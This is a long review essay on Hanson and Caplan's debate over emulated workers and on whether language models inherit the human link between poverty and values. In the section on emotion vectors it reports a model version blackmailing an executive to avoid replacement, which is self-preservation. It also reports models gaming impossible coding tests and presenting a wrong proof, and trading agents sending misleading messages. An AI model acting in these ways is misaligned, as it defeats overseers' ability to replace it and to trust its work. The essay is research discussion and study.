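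Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* distinguishes several ways of holding a person. Under full control, the owner dictates each action and threatens pain, as on a galley or in a cotton field. Where work needed judgment or initiative, owners more often let slaves manage the details and keep some income. In the loosest arrangement, the slave owes a debt and otherwise chooses where to live and work. Hanson concludes that most jobs for emulations would be complex, so full control would be inefficient for them. He adds that an owner who only wants a share of the income can get it through debt, without damaging motivation as slavery does.

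Hanson's quick review got some history wrong. It put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) gives figures from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Economic historians also settled long ago that slavery there was profitable for the average owner, according to an overview on Econlib. But much of that profit came from plantation crops, and Hanson already accepted that full control could be productive in that kind of work, so the profit is weak evidence about whether it would be productive for engineers or lawyers.

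A commenter on the review may have made the better argument against em slavery. An owner who pays a slave nothing must still pay for the hardware and electricity. If a free em earns 0.1% more than those costs, enslaving it saves only that 0.1%, so slavery loses money if monitoring costs more. The commenter also suggested that an owner could get around this by raising one em under harsh punishment, copying it, and only pretending that the punishments would continue.

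Fast ems would be hard for humans to supervise. In the comments on Caplan's July post, Peter McCluskey estimated that if a human owner checked on workers once a day, three or four years would pass between checks for an ordinary em, and thousands of years for a top manager. He compared this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago, where slavery did not work well. An owner could have other ems do the supervising, but then the cruelty would depend on those supervisors.

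Caplan believes that sympathy is the main thing protecting workers today, and he expects people to treat ems about as they treat video game characters. Hanson cited a 2007 survey in *Science* in which 2,400 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot and God. One factor, which covered capacities such as hunger, fear and pain, explained 88% of the variation in how people rated the characters' minds, and people most wanted to avoid harming the characters who scored high on it. Hanson expected ems to win sympathy because they would talk and act as though they had such feelings. He offered to bet $10,000 on a larger survey, but Caplan declined. None of the 13 characters was much like an em, so the survey supports Hanson only if people would judge ems by their behaviour.

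In the last exchange on docility, on 28 July, Caplan wrote that docile slaves earn their owners more because nobody has to spend money on frightening them. Hanson answered in *My Caplan Turing Test* that this would matter so much only if em rebellions were frequent and expensive, in which case either rebellion or extreme docility would make slaves worse workers than free ems. His reply is good for jobs where docility lowers output, as it probably would for a chief engineer. It is weaker for an em who checks invoices all day and may work just as well when docile, so Caplan could be right about part of the em economy.

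Whether ems are docile also matters to biological humans. Caplan had calculated that if each em generation had even a 0.5% chance of taking humanity's property, the chance over a calendar year, or roughly a hundred generations, would be about 40%. Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson, in a debate with him in New York, had put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Making ems docile would remove most of this danger, but it would also remove most of what makes them resemble people.

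### Five random pages

Hanson did not think docility mattered to most of his book, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, quoted 23 passages and commented on each. The table gives his verdicts on the main ones. The last column gives a separate judgment on whether each prediction depends on ems having human motives.

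| Prediction | Caplan's verdict | Needs human motives? |
|---|---|---|
| The em economy is more competitive than ours | Reasonable, and more so if ems are robot-like | No |
| Firms copy productive teams whole and displace weaker firms faster | Agrees | No |
| Few humans can earn wages | Agrees | No |
| Humans keep substantial wealth and live as retirees | Basically right if ems are robot-like | Only that ems respect property |
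| Ems stay loyal to brands for a long time | Accepts, but finds it very vague | Yes |
| Ems form clans with their copies | Rejects, because they would belong to their owners' teams | Yes |
| Copies that disagree come to feel like different people | Rejects, because he sees little role for disagreement | Yes |
| Ems invent excuses to escape social pressure | Rejects, because robot-like ems make no excuses | Yes |
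| Humans' share of total wealth shrinks | Rejects, because humans own the ems | Only that ems can own things |
| The em economy offers less product variety | Rejects, because rich humans would want more | No |

Caplan lowered his estimate from 90% wrong to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four comments in which he thought Caplan had misread the book or passed no judgment on it. Of the remaining 19 verdicts, 7 accepted the prediction and 12 disputed it, so Hanson counted himself 63% wrong. Six of the 12 disputes rested on ems being robot-like, and without them the figure would be about a third.

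The percentages mean little because they come from five pages and two judges with a stake in the result, but the pattern is clearer. The four predictions that Caplan accepted without calling them vague concern competition, copying and ownership. All six that he rejected on the premise that ems would be robot-like concern how ems see themselves and one another. None of the 23 passages is about religion or farmer values. Of these, obedience and hard work would survive on Caplan's premise, but only because owners had selected for them.

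### How far selection could move a drive

Neither side calculated how large an effect selection would have. Suppose productivity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and an owner copies the 1,000 most productive of the world's 8 billion people. That is one person in 8 million, so the cutoff is about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, and those selected average about 5.3 standard deviations above it.

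Now take a drive that slightly reduces productivity, perhaps the wish for leisure, with a correlation of −0.2. If the two traits are jointly normal, the average drive among the chosen is the correlation times their average productivity:

$$-0.2 \times 5.3 \approx -1.1$$

The most extreme selection for output possible among humans would therefore weaken the desire for leisure by about one standard deviation. Roughly one person in seven already wants leisure that little. The desire also varies nearly as much among the people selected as in the general population, and about one in seven of them would want leisure more than the average person does.

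An owner who values docility for its own sake can select for more of it. If docility and productivity are unrelated and the owner weighs them equally, the people chosen would average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean on each. Fewer than one person in 10,000 is that docile, but those chosen would be about 1.6 standard deviations less productive than if the owner had selected for productivity alone. Caplan thinks the trade-off is worthwhile and Hanson thinks it isn't. Which of them is right probably depends on the job.

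These figures assume that the owner can measure everyone perfectly and scan anyone. If only one person in a thousand volunteers, the shift in the wish for leisure falls from 1.1 to about 0.8. The bell curve is a bigger assumption, because researchers fit it to samples of thousands and nobody has good evidence that it holds at one in 8 million. The most productive people may be much further from the average than the curve predicts, and a correlation that is weak among ordinary workers may be strong, or reversed, among the very best.

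Some people also lack a drive. A few are born unable to feel pain, and some feel no sexual attraction to anyone. If 1% of people lacked some drive, and this had nothing to do with productivity, about ten of the 1,000 would lack it. If its absence gave even a small advantage at work, those ten clans could be copied easily and would take most of the market. Competition could then remove the drive from most ems, even though the first round of selection had barely changed how common it was.

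Selecting against a response rule is harder, because the rule shows itself only when circumstances change. Write a worker's discontent as

$$d = a + b\,h$$

where $h$ is hardship, $a$ is how discontented she is in comfort, and $b$ is how strongly she reacts to hardship. An owner who interviews well-paid people and picks the most contented ones is choosing for a low $a$. If $b$ is unrelated to $a$, those workers will react to poverty as much as anyone else. To find people with a low $b$, the owner would have to run one copy on high pay and another on low pay, and keep the clans whose copies behave alike. Even so, the owner can get no lower than the least responsive human available. For some responses that may be close to zero. It seems unlikely for the most general one, attending to urgent needs first, because a person without it would have trouble staying alive long enough for anyone to scan.

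### Tame animals and edited ems

Caplan's comparison with farm animals has some support. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing those that reacted least fearfully to people, and after decades many of the foxes wagged their tails and sought out their keepers. Critics have pointed out that the first foxes came from fur farms, where people had kept their ancestors for generations, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how fast wild animals can become tame. It is still good evidence that selection can greatly reduce a fear. The tame foxes still ate and mated, because Belyaev had not selected against those drives.

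Breeding can also make later foxes tamer than any of the founders, because each litter combines its parents' genes in new ways. A copy of a docile person is exactly as docile as the original, so em owners could choose only among people who already existed, unless they edited the copies. Editing, like training a new model, can produce a mind with no human precedent.

An editor could try to set $b$ to zero in the equation above, and would have a financial incentive to do so. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Alexander imagined an edited em that does the same work with 10% less processing power. If the researchers who made the edit charged 5% of its copies' wages, they would collect 5% of a whole industry's pay until someone made a better edit.

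The editor would have to find $b$ first. When a commenter on Econlib proposed keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain they could remove to do this without breaking the rest. Much of the response to poverty may be similarly hard to remove. An em who knows she can't pay next week's bills will act differently from one who can. To prevent this, engineers would have to change what she wants or weaken her ability to foresee consequences, which her employer needs. The chemical parts of the response look easier to remove. Engineers have to choose a level for each simulated hormone anyway, and Alexander's drugs need only act on moods that doctors can already alter. So early edits would probably remove dread, fatigue and low spirits, but the em would still work out what her low pay means for her.

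How much further editing went would depend on whether useful tweaks are few, as Hanson assumes, and his critics have the stronger case on this point. Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* lists reasons people give for expecting other kinds of software to beat human-like software, including fewer biases, more reliable memory and easier self-modification. Each of these is also a reason to keep editing an em. Ems would also have subjective millennia to experiment on copies of themselves.

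## How much of the human response do language models learn from human text?

An em would inherit the human response to poverty from the brain it was copied from, and an employer who wanted to remove that response would have to find it first. A language model starts as a network of random numbers, with no human responses. Any part of the link between wealth and values that it ends up with must come from training, most likely from human text.

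### How a text predictor learns about poverty

During pretraining, the network takes in a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose the passage is "The rent was due on Friday and she had eleven pounds left, so she", and the real next word is "walked". If the network gave that word a probability $p$, the training procedure charges a penalty of

$$-\ln p$$

and adjusts the network's numbers slightly so that the penalty would be smaller next time. A probability of one in fifty costs 3.9, and a probability of one in five costs 1.6.

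The network can lower its average penalty only by getting better at guessing the next word, and a character's circumstances and mood are strong clues. If a woman walks home, the next sentence is more likely to mention saving the fare if she has eleven pounds than if she has eleven million. A proud man who has lost his job turns down his brother's loan and gives a false reason, while a desperate man accepts any terms. A network that can't tell these two men apart will keep guessing badly about what they say next. Nobody labels the passages with incomes or moods, so the network has to infer them from details such as the eleven pounds.

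After training on enough text, a language model has a kind of response rule: its output varies with a character's circumstances roughly as people's words and actions do. But most text shows different people in different circumstances, and it seldom follows one person from wealth into poverty and records how her opinions change. The model therefore learns mainly how the poor differ from the rich. As in the surveys of nations, that difference reflects upbringing and culture as well as adult adjustment, so a model writing as an accountant who has just lost her income might immediately answer like someone who has been poor since birth.

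People with schooling and leisure write far more than subsistence farmers do, and much of the text about the very poor comes from novelists, officials and reporters. So part of what a model learns about poverty is how better-off people imagine it.

### How one character becomes the default

After pretraining, a network can continue a miser's letter or a monk's diary equally well, and it has no settled character. Post-training gives it one in two steps. Developers first write sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as they would like, and train the network to continue in the same way. They then collect ratings of its answers and adjust it to make the better-rated kind more likely. Afterwards the model writes as the assistant unless prompted to write as someone else.

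Developers can't write a training example for every situation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) that a model may fill the gaps with what it learned about human behaviour in pretraining. The company compares this to a method actor getting inside a character's head to play the part well.

Pay is probably one of the gaps in an assistant's training. Developers train the assistant to be honest and to refuse to help with crimes, but they have less reason to show it what to do when its budget runs out or another model gets the better job. Outside science fiction, human text has no record of unpaid assistants that exist in thousands of copies, so the model's closest examples are human workers.

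### Describing, acting and choosing

Researchers who say that a model has learned the link between wealth and values could mean three things. The model can describe the link if it correctly predicts how income, rank or shortage relates to what people think and do. It can act out the link if, when a prompt gives it a role, its choices change with the role's circumstances. Or the link can affect the model's own choices, so that with no role assigned it chooses differently when its own pay, workload or supplies change.

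A forecast about artificial workers depends on the model's own choices. A well-fed novelist can accurately describe a starving farmer and write his dialogue, but we can't infer from this what the novelist would do in a famine. The boundary between a role and the model's own conduct is not perfectly sharp, because the assistant is also a character that training produced. Experiments can still distinguish the two, because researchers can either tell the model to be a poor person or leave the assistant as it is and change what happens to it.

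### Models as students of the poor

The largest test of description uses the World Values Survey. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models to predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories from their survey profiles, then compared the predictions with people's actual answers. The profiles included each person's own estimate of their household's place on a ten-step scale of incomes in their country.

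| Source | Rise in life satisfaction per income step | Average spread of answers within an income step |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.217 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.95 |

All six models got the direction of the link between income and values right but slightly overstated its strength. In five of them, the standard deviation was less than half the human figure. The models reproduced the difference between a typical poor person and a typical rich one, but they made poor people too similar to one another.

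The models did better on a subtler pattern, that satisfaction varies more among the poor than among the rich. All six reproduced it once Powdthavee adjusted for their smaller overall spread. In the lowest income step, people's answers varied about 45% more than the human average, and Claude's predictions about 58% more than its own average.

He then varied income alone, which no survey can do, by giving each of 2,000 profiles all ten incomes in turn. Higher income strongly raised the satisfaction that Claude Sonnet 5 predicted, but it had essentially no consistent effect on the spread. When he deleted income from the profiles, the extra spread among the poor remained, so the model must have inferred it from other details, such as schooling, work and hardship.

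The model treats a stated income as though it makes a difference by itself. This survey can't show whether income makes as much difference to real people, because it compares different people at one time. Life satisfaction is also not a value in Hanson's sense. The study tested how well models have learned what goes with wealth, but not whether they would predict that a poorer man prays more.

Training a language model on human choices can make its own choices more like them. Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, is the open language model Llama 3.1 70B with further training on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiment data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes its results on a task in which people make two choices in a row. Some people plan ahead and others mostly repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and Centaur reproduced this division in similar proportions.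 It matched human variety better than the prompted models did in Powdthavee's study.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition. It gives no mechanism for how people think, and the same method could fit data that had nothing to do with human minds. This matters for anyone hoping to use such a model in place of an em, because psychology experiments mostly last an hour and pay small sums. A model could predict their results well and still be wrong about a worker after ten years on a subsistence wage.

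### Rich and poor gamblers

Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model's choices change with the wealth of the role it plays. He told GPT-4.1 that it was a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50, and let it play simulated slot machines. In each round it could bet or stop, for up to 50 rounds. One machine was fair, one made the player lose money on average, and one became more likely to pay out after each loss. The model played 150 sessions in each role.

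The rich character played 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income character 7.8 and the poor character 37.4. The rich character usually left without betting, while more than half of the poor character's sessions reached the limit. The poor character also bet a larger share of its starting balance per round, about 13.5% compared with 4.5% for the middle-income character. Dubedy sees this as a sign of prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people who feel they are losing take chances that people who feel secure avoid.

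The prompts explain at least some of this more simply. The rich character's assigned goal was to preserve its wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor character's was to take calculated risks to improve its situation. The model may only have been following these instructions. Separating the effect of wealth from that of the instructions would require rerunning the experiment with the goals swapped or removed.

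Even so, the model's ratings of the risk hardly changed as the poor character kept playing, and it barely distinguished the losing machine from the one that rewarded patience. On the losing machine, it reported feeling cautious 302 times while also reporting a risk-seeking strategy. A real gambler's mood would probably follow his losses at least loosely. The model seems to have fixed the poor gambler's behavior at the start and added suitable feelings as it went along. Running short of cash before payday did not make the surveyed American households more willing to take risks. A model trained on many stories about poor gamblers could easily exaggerate how much poverty makes people gamble.

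Other studies find that models follow the role they are given. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), two models divided money between stocks and bonds in ways that suited the person in the prompt, such as a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) built characters from survey answers about family, work and income, and found a pattern consistent with what it calls identity essentialism, in which a simulated person's answers depend too much on their social category. This is much the same fault as the missing variety in Powdthavee's predictions, and it means that a poor character in a model's output is likely to be a typical one.

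### When the model's own circumstances change

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a post on the newsletter Free Systems, describes an experiment on whether working conditions affect the political views that models express. In 3,680 sessions, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. In half the sessions a manager soon accepted the work, and in the other half the manager rejected adequate summaries five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied whether pay was equal, whether the manager was polite, and whether poor performers risked being shut down and replaced. The model then answered a survey about politics.

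After the repetitive work, the models expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy and agreed more that society needs radical restructuring. The shifts were only about 2% to 5% of the seven-point scale, though the largest, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 0.6 standard deviations, which is considerable by the usual conventions. That model also became more favourable to unions and redistribution, unlike the other two. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference.

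The models moved left on economic questions after a bad experience at work, as Americans did after entering adulthood in a recession. But Hanson's farmers respond to hardship by deferring to authority, while the models became more critical of authority. The models were trained on a lot of writing about strikes and factory work, which often features workers whose bosses keep rejecting good work for no reason. The researchers suggest that the models may have been taking on the persona of people who do such jobs.

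The experiment does not rule out that income matters to models. The models were paid in credits that bought nothing, while repeated rejections filled much of the conversation they were continuing. Some of their writing also showed that they recognised they were in an experiment. The post reports only what they wrote in surveys, tweets and opinion pieces. The researchers planned to study whether models with these attitudes would shirk or sabotage their work, but had not done so.

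Other experiments observe behavior directly. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents trade goods with each other in a long simulation, and language models check their messages for misleading or otherwise misaligned content. An agent's odds of sending such a message were 58% higher when its stock was in the lowest quarter for that run. An agent short of goods might mislead others to get some, or it might be too busy to check what it writes. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and either could also apply to a person short of money.

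This result is fragile. With a different judge, the increase in the odds fell to 36% or 31%, and with three judges combined it was 10%, all small enough to be due to chance. The result held when the researchers compared each agent only with itself at other times, so it isn't simply due to careless agents running out of stock more often.

*The Energy Society* (2026) is the closest study to the case of the accountant who earned her wage in computing time. Its agents earn energy by doing jobs and use it up by working out what to do. When the researchers cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round, the larger models dropped out sooner, but three small ones stayed active to the end. In the version where agents cooperated, two agents did better than before the cut, earning about 1.3 units of energy for each unit they used. Scarcity may have helped these agents because a shorter list of jobs takes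 less computation to read, a benefit with no obvious counterpart in human poverty.

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to rank. The researchers told eight models that they were competing with another model for points and let them choose how many points each side received. In one version, a model could take 5 points while its rival got 7, or take 4 while its rival got 1. The second option gives the model one point less but turns a two-point deficit into a three-point lead. The researchers then told the model whether it was ahead or behind, and by how much, and let it change its choice.

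Some models gave up their own points to reduce the rival's advantage, while others took the most they could get. When asked directly about envy, the models mostly denied it, but several changed their choices once there was a rival to beat, so a model's description of itself was a poor guide to its conduct. The envy scores should be interpreted with care, because the formula for one part of the score rises as a model gives up its own points, while the accompanying text describes that part as how strongly the model puts itself first. The choices are easier to interpret, and they varied between models much as they did among the Harvard respondents, about half of whom gave up income for rank.

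### Something like desperation

An experiment on behaviour can't show whether a model cheats because of an internal state or for some other reason. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the research that Anthropic summarised in its own post, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which at each point in the text is a long list of numbers. For each emotion they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

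$$v_{\text{desperate}} = \bar h_{\text{desperate}} - \bar h_{\text{all}}$$

An emotion vector is a direction in the model's activity that goes with one emotion. Some unrelated variation, found in neutral text, was removed from these vectors. The vector for "desperate" became active when a user described eighteen months of unemployment and an eviction notice. Its most direct effect on the output is to make words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely.

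To see whether the vectors cause anything, the researchers steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a vector to its activity while it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers had a language model choose between every pair of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, as used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. A state the model learned from human writing can therefore change its stated preferences.

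Anthropic also reported how desperation affected Claude's behavior. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22% of these scenarios. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. The released model rarely uses blackmail. In another test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. Steering toward "desperate" also increased cheating.

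Adding a state resembling desperation therefore changed what the model did. The result comes from one model in contrived situations, and it does not show whether the model feels anything. It also does not show whether a real shortage would change the model's behaviour, which is the question that matters for poverty. Anthropic shows the "desperate" vector becoming active late in a coding session, when Claude notices it is using up its token budget, the amount of text it can still process. But this was an illustration from one session, and the steering was artificial. To test the effect of a shortage, an experiment would have to shrink the budget, leave the vector alone and count how often the model cheats.

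Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that "emotions" is the right description of what emotion vectors represent. She suggests that the model represents its situation, such as having few options left or being observed, and that the vectors capture this because people describe such situations in emotional words. Adding the "desperate" vector would then change the model's behavior by making it act more like someone running out of options.

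Peiris takes her evidence mainly from the system card, or safety report, for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common and negative ones made them rarer, which fits badly with the idea that managing a model's distress will keep it safe. In another case, desperation rose as the model failed to prove something unprovable, dropped when it settled on a trivial trick, and gave way to hope and satisfaction as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds the satisfaction strange if these are emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often pleased with wrong answers, so this part of the argument is weak. She also points out that the model's writing sometimes stayed calm while steering toward desperation made it cheat more, but this is weak too, because desperate people can be calm.

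The disagreement matters in practice because, on her account, a model steered toward calm could still behave like an agent with few options. She proposes applying the emotion vectors and the other tools for reading a model's activity to the same episodes to see which changes first. Which of them is right matters less for the link between wealth and values, because either way the model has learned to take extreme measures when it has few options, probably from human writing.

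### What the model does not have

A language model has none of the brain circuits that hunger acts on in a person or an em. Sofroniew and colleagues expect models to have learned concepts of hunger and fatigue from text, as they learned concepts of emotions, though assistants rarely express these states outside role-play. If a prompt says that the assistant hasn't eaten for two days, the model can draw on the many descriptions of starving people in its training text. But it has no hunger that builds over time and would make it bring up food when the prompt doesn't mention it.

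The researchers found no evidence that the assistant's emotional state persists in the network's activity. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and when Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions. The model can refer back to earlier text in the same conversation, so a bad start can still affect the end. But using a model does not ordinarily change its network, so each new conversation starts from the same state. The slow parts of the human response, such as the wear of long stress or the lasting effects of childhood poverty, therefore cannot build up across conversations.

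Notes can partly substitute for memory. In a smaller follow-up to the overwork experiment, the researchers asked each model to write a short note for a future instance of itself. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but almost all discussed the working conditions, and one by Gemini advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Fresh instances read the notes and then did the easy version of the job. Those that read notes from instances given the repetitive work still expressed more radical views on average. Some agents already keep such files to improve at their tasks, so a bad job can affect later instances, though an employer can read and delete the files.

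A working model also has no income. A customer pays for the computing, so the model can't run out of money as an em on a subsistence wage can. In the trading simulation and *The Energy Society*, researchers gave agents stock or energy that could run down, which is closer to a livelihood but lasts only as long as the experiment.

In Ramamoorthy and colleagues' game, the researchers made up the choices of the model's rival. No rival could resent a mean choice or repay a generous one, and the two would never meet again. People care about rank partly because the neighbours who respect them today will help them next year. A model that gives up points to stay ahead may be reproducing a habit from human writing without the continuing relationships that make it useful to people.

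### Are AIs our cultural descendants?

Hanson no longer relies only on copied brains to connect humans with their artificial successors. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that AIs are literally our descendants. He writes that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar future things it causes to exist, and passing on DNA is only one way to cause them. Humans have evolved mainly through culture for hundreds of thousands of years. By this definition, a novel that other writers imitate has descendants, and so does a pebble kicked into other pebbles, though its line soon stops.

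He thinks the descendants most worth favouring are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are most likely to spread. He thinks advanced AIs qualify because they are "inheriting pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting", and he expects their capacity to inherit to keep growing.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace about how AIs would inherit human values. Hanson argues that we put children in situations where they have to act as though they share our values, and eventually they do share them. Developers make AIs act this way too, because such products sell, so the same thing should happen to AIs. Grace doubts that the two cases are alike. She thinks human values can vary only so much, possibly because humans are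 a particular kind of biological creature, while an AI could have any values at all. Hanson replies that anthropology shows human values to be highly plastic. He adds that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars* because we made it care. Grace answers, in Lantz's paraphrase, that it can "pretend it cares, briefly".

That short answer contains two objections, "pretend" and "briefly". The steering results count against "pretend" if it means that the feelings appear only in what the model writes, because changing the internal state also changed what the model did. They support "briefly", since the state lasts only as long as it is relevant to the text. Hanson replies that later AIs will care, but this is a prediction about systems with more continuity than today's, so experiments on current models can't refute it.

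The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a different objection, that Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values relevantly like ours. An AI fits in if it behaves suitably under the conditions in which people train and use it. The two neighbours who bought the cheapest bread both fitted in at the bakery, but one of them would have changed shops after a pay rise. Similarly, an AI that acts like a good employee while humans supervise it may have an employee's response rules or quite different ones, and we can't tell which from its conduct at work. Carlsmith does accept Hanson's uncomfortable point that human values may change enormously even without AI.

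Some of Hanson's readers object that imitation can't replace a shared design. One commenter on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* wrote that AIs don't think like us and that their brains and bodies don't work like ours, so they might as well be alien invaders. A related argument is that upbringing produces fairly well-behaved adults partly because every child's brain has much the same structure and grows by much the same rules. We therefore have little reason to expect the same lessons to produce the same adult from a learner built differently.

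Even if Hanson's definition of a descendant is correct, it may tell us little about the link between wealth and values, because his account of that link also depends on fear and on instincts that humans evolved as foragers. A model that inherits only human culture gets the sermons and proverbs, but it gets the fear only to the extent that text can teach it, and it has no forager instincts to return to when the pressure eases. Text may teach more of this response than critics expect, since modern writing describes many people who grow rich and relax. But the model would then be following a pattern it had read about, and different training documents or further post-training could change that pattern.

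## Could a trained system develop such responses without inheriting them?

A machine could learn a response to poverty from human writing, but a system trained without any might also behave differently when it ran short of resources. Some responses to scarcity follow from the task itself, because a choice that is sensible for someone with plenty can be fatal for someone with little. Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour suits their surroundings, have worked out a simple case.

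### The energy-budget rule

A small bird on a winter evening has time to visit one more feeder, and it must eat enough to survive the night. One feeder always gives 8 units of food. The other gives nothing half the time and 16 units the other half, so both give 8 on average. The bird's best choice depends on how much it needs.

| Food the bird needs | Chance of surviving with a sure 8 | Chance of surviving with 0 or 16 | Better choice |
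|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Either |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | Sure 8 |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | Gamble |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | Either |

The biologist David Stephens formalised this idea in 1981 as the energy-budget rule, under which an animal should avoid risk if it expects to meet its needs and seek risk if it expects to fall short. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the experiment that started this research, in which Thomas Caraco and colleagues let yellow-eyed juncos choose between a fixed number of seeds and a varying number with the same average. Juncos with enough energy preferred the fixed number, and those running short preferred the varying one. The paper adds the later correction that an animal has no reason to care about risk when its budget is very high or very low, as in the first and last rows of the table.

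Other animals follow the rule only loosely. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided the riskier food patches when travel between patches was short, but not when it was long, which made food harder to get. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* concludes that a large literature gives the rule only weak support. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice did the opposite of what the rule predicts: they were indifferent to risk when well fed and avoided it when short of food or water. But a hungry laboratory mouse may not be in danger of starving, so the table might not describe its situation.

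These results count against the rule as a description of how animals behave. They matter less for a machine, because the table shows which choice works best whether or not any animal makes it.

### A learner with no ancestors

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. Suppose engineers put such an agent in the bird's place and give it a reward of 1 if it gets enough food and 0 if it doesn't. For each feeder and each level of need, it keeps an estimate $Q$ of the reward to expect, and after every visit it moves that estimate a little toward the reward $r$ it received:

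$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the step size. After many visits with a need of 10, the estimate is near 0 for the sure feeder and near 0.5 for the gamble. With a need of 6, the estimates are near 1 and 0.5. An agent that picks the higher estimate will gamble only when the sure feeder won't meet its need, and it learns to do this without inheriting the response from ancestors that faced starvation.

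The engineers could easily have produced an agent whose choice did not depend on need. If they had rewarded it for food instead of survival, both feeders would have been worth 8. For its choice to depend on need, the agent must also be able to sense that need. Suppose needs of 6 and 10 are equally common. An agent that can't tell them apart survives half the time whichever feeder it chooses, while one that can tell them apart survives three quarters of the time.

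*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) made a similar comparison with simulated foragers. Agents that could sense how full they were lived longer than agents that couldn't. They often waited in front of food before eating it, but only when they were nearly full and would have wasted some. Other researchers have trained agents to forage well without copying an animal. *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (2023) gives a mathematical argument that reinforcement learning converges on the best search strategy in a standard model of foraging. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), agents made nearly optimal decisions about when to leave a patch of food, and some developed internal activity resembling recordings from the brains of foraging primates. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), agents rewarded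 for keeping hunger, thirst and fatigue low learned to return to food patches they had found earlier.

The range of circumstances in training also matters. An agent that has only needed 10 units learns to gamble. If its need falls to 6 after it has stopped learning, it may keep gambling and die half the time when it could always have survived. It would then have a fixed trait, which an observer would mistake for a love of risk. If the agent had been trained on both needs, it would have learned a response rule instead.

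### When running out of money ends the game

A trained agent might also have no habit for scarcity and instead work out what to do. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that maximises reward but has to stop when its budget reaches zero. The agent's losses are limited because it can't owe more than it has. It also earns nothing after it stops, so continuing has value.

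In one of their examples, the agent has \$1 and plays three rounds. Each round it can take a silver coin that always pays \$1, or flip a gold coin that wins or loses \$10 with equal chance. Silver pays \$1 more per round on average, but gold is the best first move because losing costs the agent only the dollar it has, while winning leaves it with \$11 and two rounds to play. The expected final total is about \$6.88 if it starts with gold, and \$6.50 if it starts with silver.

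With ten rounds the answer changes, because taking silver every time yields \$11, while flipping gold first and then taking silver gives an even chance of \$20 or nothing, which averages \$10. More generally, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a poor agent tends to gamble near the end of its run and to be careful when it has a long future, while an agent with a large enough budget chooses whatever pays most on average. Poverty therefore has no single effect on risk-taking, even for a perfectly rational agent.

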